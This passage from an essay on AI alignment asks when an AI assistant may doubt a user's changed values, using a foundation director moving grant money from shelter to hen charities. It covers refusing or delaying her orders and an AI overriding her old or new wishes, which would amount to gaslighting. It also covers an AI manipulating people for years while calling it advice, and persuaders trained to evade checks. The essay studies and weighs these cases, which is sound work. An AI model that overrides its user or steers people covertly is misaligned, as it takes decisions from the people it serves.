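The researcher whose question had prompted this argument replied that even better understanding isn't enough. His example used abstract payoffs, but the same point applies to a choice between two shelter providers. Suppose the director thinks that a grant to the first would house 60 people and a grant to the second would house 120, when the true figures are 30 and 40. The AI shows her accurate records for the second provider only. She corrects that figure to 40, so her beliefs are more accurate than before, but she then gives the money to the first provider because she still thinks it would house 60. The grant houses 30 people, ten fewer than if the AI had shown her nothing.

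The same researcher pointed out that Armstrong had shown only that simple definitions fail, which doesn't prove that no definition could succeed. Another reader said teachers measure understanding all the time. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so a person who calls it education is already relying on some of his or her own values. He didn't think the problem was hopeless, because designers could ban the most extreme practices, and an AI whose values were close to ours would have less reason to manipulate us. He thought this would take some human values but not all of them.

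That is a smaller concession for the director's AI than it sounds. Its test has to be neutral between hens and homeless people, but it can still favour real studies over invented ones, because the director's own standards of evidence already do.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, goes further than Armstrong. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for a definition of manipulation robust enough to build into a powerful AI's motives, and suspects that there isn't one. He thinks the ordinary idea depends on a false picture of free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will and stop there, as if his desires, unlike everything else, had no causes. The better an AI can predict people, the less sense it will make to the AI to ask whether a choice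 was really theirs.

Byrnes adds that people call an influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. Those who are good at influencing others seldom conclude that they should stop. An AI that aims to avoid manipulation but has another strong goal might do the same, nudging people towards that goal for years while classifying its influence as advice.

The point about free will seems less damaging than the point about wording. A maths teacher may be able to predict with near certainty that a pupil will accept a proof, and she can also predict that the pupil would reject it if it had an obvious gap. The forger in version D can't make that second prediction about his studies. Neither prediction assumes an uncaused will, so one can distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation even if everything has a cause, at least when there is a fact for the pupil to get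 right. Byrnes's scepticism is much harder to answer when the question is how much a hen's pain matters.

#### Earlier proposals

Byrnes reviews other alignment researchers' attempts, including Max Harms's suggestion to compare a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and to penalise the AI for any difference. Harms offered this only as a stopgap, and admitted that it would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse, because plain facts also change what people want.

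A more generous baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. On this proposal, the AI counsels her if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away. Byrnes takes the idea seriously but isn't sure that such a conclusion exists or that people would like it, and he can't see how to train an AI to aim at it. The director's AI would also have to know what she would eventually think about hens, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need to consider how she came to think it.

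Other proposals start from agency. Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" treats something as an agent when its results are easier to predict than its actions, as when a chess master will probably win but nobody can foresee the moves. Byrnes objects that brainwashing would leave this kind of agency intact, because someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible could still pursue them with great ingenuity. Jacob Cannell hoped that an AI would learn to protect its own goals from tampering and then extend the same protection to people. But an AI that wants paperclips wants to keep that goal, whereas people are still working out what they want and would like some help.

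The proposal Byrnes likes best would have the AI give people relevant information without aiming at any particular conclusion. He still rejects it, because he wants advanced AI to explain surprising truths, and he thinks a good explainer has to notice where people are confused and try to correct them. This is a serious problem for an AI that teaches. The director's AI has an easier job, since it can try hard to make sure she knows a study is fake without caring which charity she then picks. But informing her and steering her choice are not fully separate, because an AI that can guess how she will react to a fact may choose its facts with that reaction in mind.

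Lastly, an AI could learn which interactions people judge good or bad and copy those judgements. Byrnes worries that the judgements can drift, so an AI that changed people's standards slowly enough could always meet the standards they held at the time.

#### Replies to the sceptics

In one of several replies to Byrnes's post, a reader argued that a workable idea of non-manipulation must exist, because any general problem-solver has to divide a problem into parts. If the part of a mind that is trying to dry a sweater could take over the part that wants to look nice this evening, no complicated plan would succeed. Capable minds must have some way to stop this, and the same principle might apply between an AI and a person. Byrnes thinks people just keep the larger aim in mind while they dry the sweater. The reader answered that people often lose sight of the larger aim, but he conceded that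 his argument doesn't show what the principle is.

Another reader agreed that there is no sharp line but thought people could draw a good enough one themselves. They could tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation and to report borderline cases. An AI that likes pink ponies might then report that it plans to keep describing futures in ways that make ponies look attractive, and the user could tell it to stop. A critic replied that this gives the decision to the wrong person, because the user may approve each step as it comes even though today he would be horrified by where the steps lead.

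A third reply was that there are plenty of clear cases, and that people can consent to influence, as they do with therapists and coaches. Someone else pointed out that a fair number of people who consent to coaching later say the coach manipulated them.

The second reply seems about right for the director's AI, and the critic's objection seems about right for the systems that worry Byrnes. People can tell a forged study from a real one without a perfect definition of manipulation, just as they can recognise a bald man without a rule about the number of hairs. A vague boundary becomes dangerous when something powerful is trying to exploit it. If a company trained persuaders against the AI's checks, the persuaders would learn whatever forms of manipulation the checks missed.

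### How sure the AI would have to be

A test that usually gets things right can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose that 10 of 100 value changes are illegitimate. A test catches 80% of those, and wrongly flags 15% of the other 90. It then flags 8 illegitimate changes and 13.5 legitimate ones, so the chance that a flagged change is illegitimate is

8 ÷ (8 + 13.5) = 37%.

These rates are invented and rather optimistic, given how badly researchers' detectors have done on hard examples. The result also depends heavily on how common illegitimate changes are.

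| Illegitimate changes per 100 | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 13.5 | 37% |
| 50 | 40 | 7.5 | 84% |

Nobody knows which row of the table describes real life. Someone who controls a large budget and has been the target of several campaigns is presumably further down than someone choosing a hobby.

Whether 37% is enough depends on what the AI would do about it. Let *p* be the probability that the change is illegitimate. If the AI intervenes, it risks interfering with a legitimate change, which costs C_false. If it does nothing, it risks letting an illegitimate change through, which costs C_miss. Its expected costs are

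intervening: (1 − *p*) × C_false

doing nothing: *p* × C_miss.

Intervening is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose the intervention is to refuse the director's order, and wrongly refusing is three times as bad as letting a manipulated order through. The threshold is then 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, so a flag that is right 37% of the time doesn't justify refusing. If the intervention is a short delay, and a needless delay is a tenth as bad as letting a manipulated order through, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9%, so the same flag does justify delaying.

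If each miss counts as 1 unit of harm, always complying results in 10 units across all 100 changes. Refusing every flagged order results in 42.5, much worse than using no test at all, because the AI wrongly overrides 13.5 people at 3 units each and still misses 2 bad changes. Briefly delaying the flagged orders results in only 3.35, with 1.35 from needless delays and 2 from misses.

The last figure assumes that a delay always prevents the harm. If it prevents the harm only half the time, the benefit halves and the threshold for delaying rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%, which is still well below 37%. But in the table's top row, a flag is right only 5% of the time, so even the short delay isn't worth it.

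Before any test, each change has a 10% chance of being illegitimate, which is just over the 9% threshold. On these numbers, an AI with no test could reasonably put a short wait on every large, sudden change. People do this with cooling-off periods for expensive purchases, without accusing the buyer of anything. With the test, most people can skip the wait, since only 2 of the 78.5 unflagged changes, or about 2.5%, are illegitimate.

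### What the AI could do

The AI should comply by default when a change raises no particular concern, or when it raises some concern but is small or reversible. If the director wants to try a £500 grant to an animal charity, the AI doesn't need to investigate her reasons.

Asking has almost no downside if the AI words the question neutrally. For example, "What led you to this?" gives her a chance to mention the studies in version D, whereas asking "Are you sure you want to abandon the people you promised to house?" is a milder form of what the caller did in version C. The AI should also ask about changes towards shelter, because if it questions only moves away from shelter, she will learn which answer it favors.

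The AI could also tell her what it has noticed. In version D it could say that it can't find two of the studies, and in version B it could show her the shelter's latest results along with anything it knows that supports the advocate. This would give her a chance to reconsider, and she would lose only a few minutes if the AI had misread the situation. In version C, where she already knows about the calls, the AI could ask whether she would like to wait a few weeks without them before confirming the order.

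Delay makes most sense for steps that nobody can undo. Giving notice to a hostel may put its residents on the street, and a charity can't return a grant it has spent. The AI also has to be even-handed in how it delays. If it "waits" by renewing the shelter contract for another year, it has carried out her old wish. Holding the money for three weeks leaves both options open, unless a payment falls due on Friday. In that case no choice is neutral, and the AI should tell her so. A delay also needs an end date that she knows about and can bring forward, because an open-ended delay is an undisclosed refusal.

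A second source can make the AI much more confident. If another test with the same error rates flags the same change for independent reasons, the probability rises from 37% to about 76%, just above the threshold for refusing. But real tests are rarely independent. Two language models trained on similar text may both flag a change because of the advocate's tone, and the second result would then add little evidence. A farm inspector's report is a better second source because the inspector hasn't seen the conversation.

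The remaining option is refusal, which is seldom the best choice even when *p* is high, because the threshold compares it only with doing nothing. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the order in version D rests on the forged studies. Refusing would prevent the harm, but telling her what it suspects would very likely prevent it too, and would leave the decision to her. A temporary refusal is easier to defend when telling her can't work, perhaps because someone has broken into her email account or because she lives with people who control what she reads, as Elsa did in the cult.

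### Filters and limits

Dai's automated filter would flag messages that an uncompromised person would be unlikely to write. In the foundation case, it would have to flag the director's email in all six versions or in none, because the wording is the same in each. Because the filter would detect surprise, it could also flag honest changes of mind, which are often surprising.

Dai saw this danger and imagined someone who changes his mind and wants to discuss it with a friend, but whose own AI warns him that the friend's AI may flag him as suspicious and block him. Once people held back for that reason, moral progress would depend on what the filters would allow. A bad filter would also be hard to fix, because anyone who suggested an improvement might be trying to weaken it.

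Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher he was debating, preferred to judge a message by its likely effect rather than by who sent it. He thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one. If an attacker generates many messages and sends whichever works best, an equally capable defender can predict that message's effect and, after several such messages, notice that they all push in the same direction. But the defender never sees the messages the attacker threw away. Messages that keep pushing the director towards hens might come from a manipulator, or there might be good reasons to help hens.

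*Constructive Alignment*, which proposes the cap on how far an AI may shift someone's preferences, sets one limit on the distance at each step and another on the sum of those distances over time. Under the second limit, a lasting shift counts again each week. If an AI shifts someone's preferences by one unit in week 1 of a 50-week period and the shift lasts, it uses 50 units of its allowance, while the same shift in week 50 uses one. The second limit therefore restricts early, lasting influence the most, and that includes good teaching as well as successful propaganda.

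*Constructive Alignment* sets four other constraints. A system shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values. It should also leave her with a life she endorses by the values she holds at the end of the period, a test with the same weakness as any appeal to later approval. The other two constraints are more useful here. A system must not increase the expected error in the factual beliefs that shape someone's preferences, which is close to the check for false premises and explicitly leaves out moral disagreement. When a system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep her options open, which supports delaying irreversible steps. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the baseline, the measures and the size of the limits for others to choose, and concedes that not intervening is a poor baseline for people whose preferences already involve addiction or discrimination.

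Micah Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule in the 2024 paper that told the story of Alice and her diet. Their formal model treats a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI's actions can change. According to *Constructive Alignment*, the paper found that each common training method implicitly favours the preferences a person has at some particular time. Copying people's demonstrations favours their early preferences, while training on their later feedback favours the ones they have after the AI has influenced them. The stricter rule would allow only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes, so the rule will often recommend it.

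Under this rule, the director's AI couldn't move the money to animal charities, because that conflicts with her old values. It might not be able to spend the money on shelter either, because by her new values the hens need it. It could still look up the studies or ask the hostel to hold its price for a month. The rule is quite sensible for the next three weeks, but as a permanent policy it would leave the budget unspent while people slept outside.

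### The developers' own rules

AI companies have mostly written rules about what their own models may do to people. Besides the warning sign about disclosure, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their own interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, said that an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis.

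These rules borrow from several philosophical accounts without choosing between them, which is probably wise. They also apply to how the director's AI responds to her, including which facts about the shelter it shows her. But they cover what an assistant may do to its user, so the AI could follow both documents and still have to decide whether to send the money when somebody else has manipulated the director.

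### Misusing the charge of manipulation

Accusing someone of having been manipulated is an effective way to dismiss what she says. Suppose the director's brother thinks hens are a ridiculous cause and tells the board that activists have manipulated her. He can treat her agreement as confirmation and her denial as what a manipulated person would say, so he never has to discuss hens.

An AI could do the same without meaning to. It has spent months arranging shelter, and its training may have taught it to finish what it starts. It has also been one of the influences on the director all along, because it has filled her inbox with news of the hostels. The company that made it may have interests too. If it then says that her new view isn't really hers and that it will follow the old one until she recovers, it comes close to gaslighting her.

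Armstrong once proposed that a process for learning someone's values is suspect if the values it ends up with depend heavily on the AI's initial goals. To apply this check, the director could ask whether an AI that had spent the year running animal sanctuaries would have raised the same concerns about her message. Armstrong noticed that his check could miss an AI that turns a person into someone who agrees with whatever it suggests. This could serve AIs with very different goals, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

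The AI's record is easier to examine. If the AI has questioned nine of ten decisions to cut the shelter budget and one of ten to increase it, the director has good reason to discount its next warning, unless the cuts were less justified. She can discover this pattern only if the AI keeps a list of when it did and didn't intervene, and lets her or someone she trusts read it.

The AI should also state a specific concern and say in advance what would resolve it. For example, it could say that it will send the money once she has seen the inspection reports and confirmed the order. She can then meet that condition whichever way she decides. If the AI would be satisfied only by her going back to funding shelter, it isn't testing how she came by her new value.
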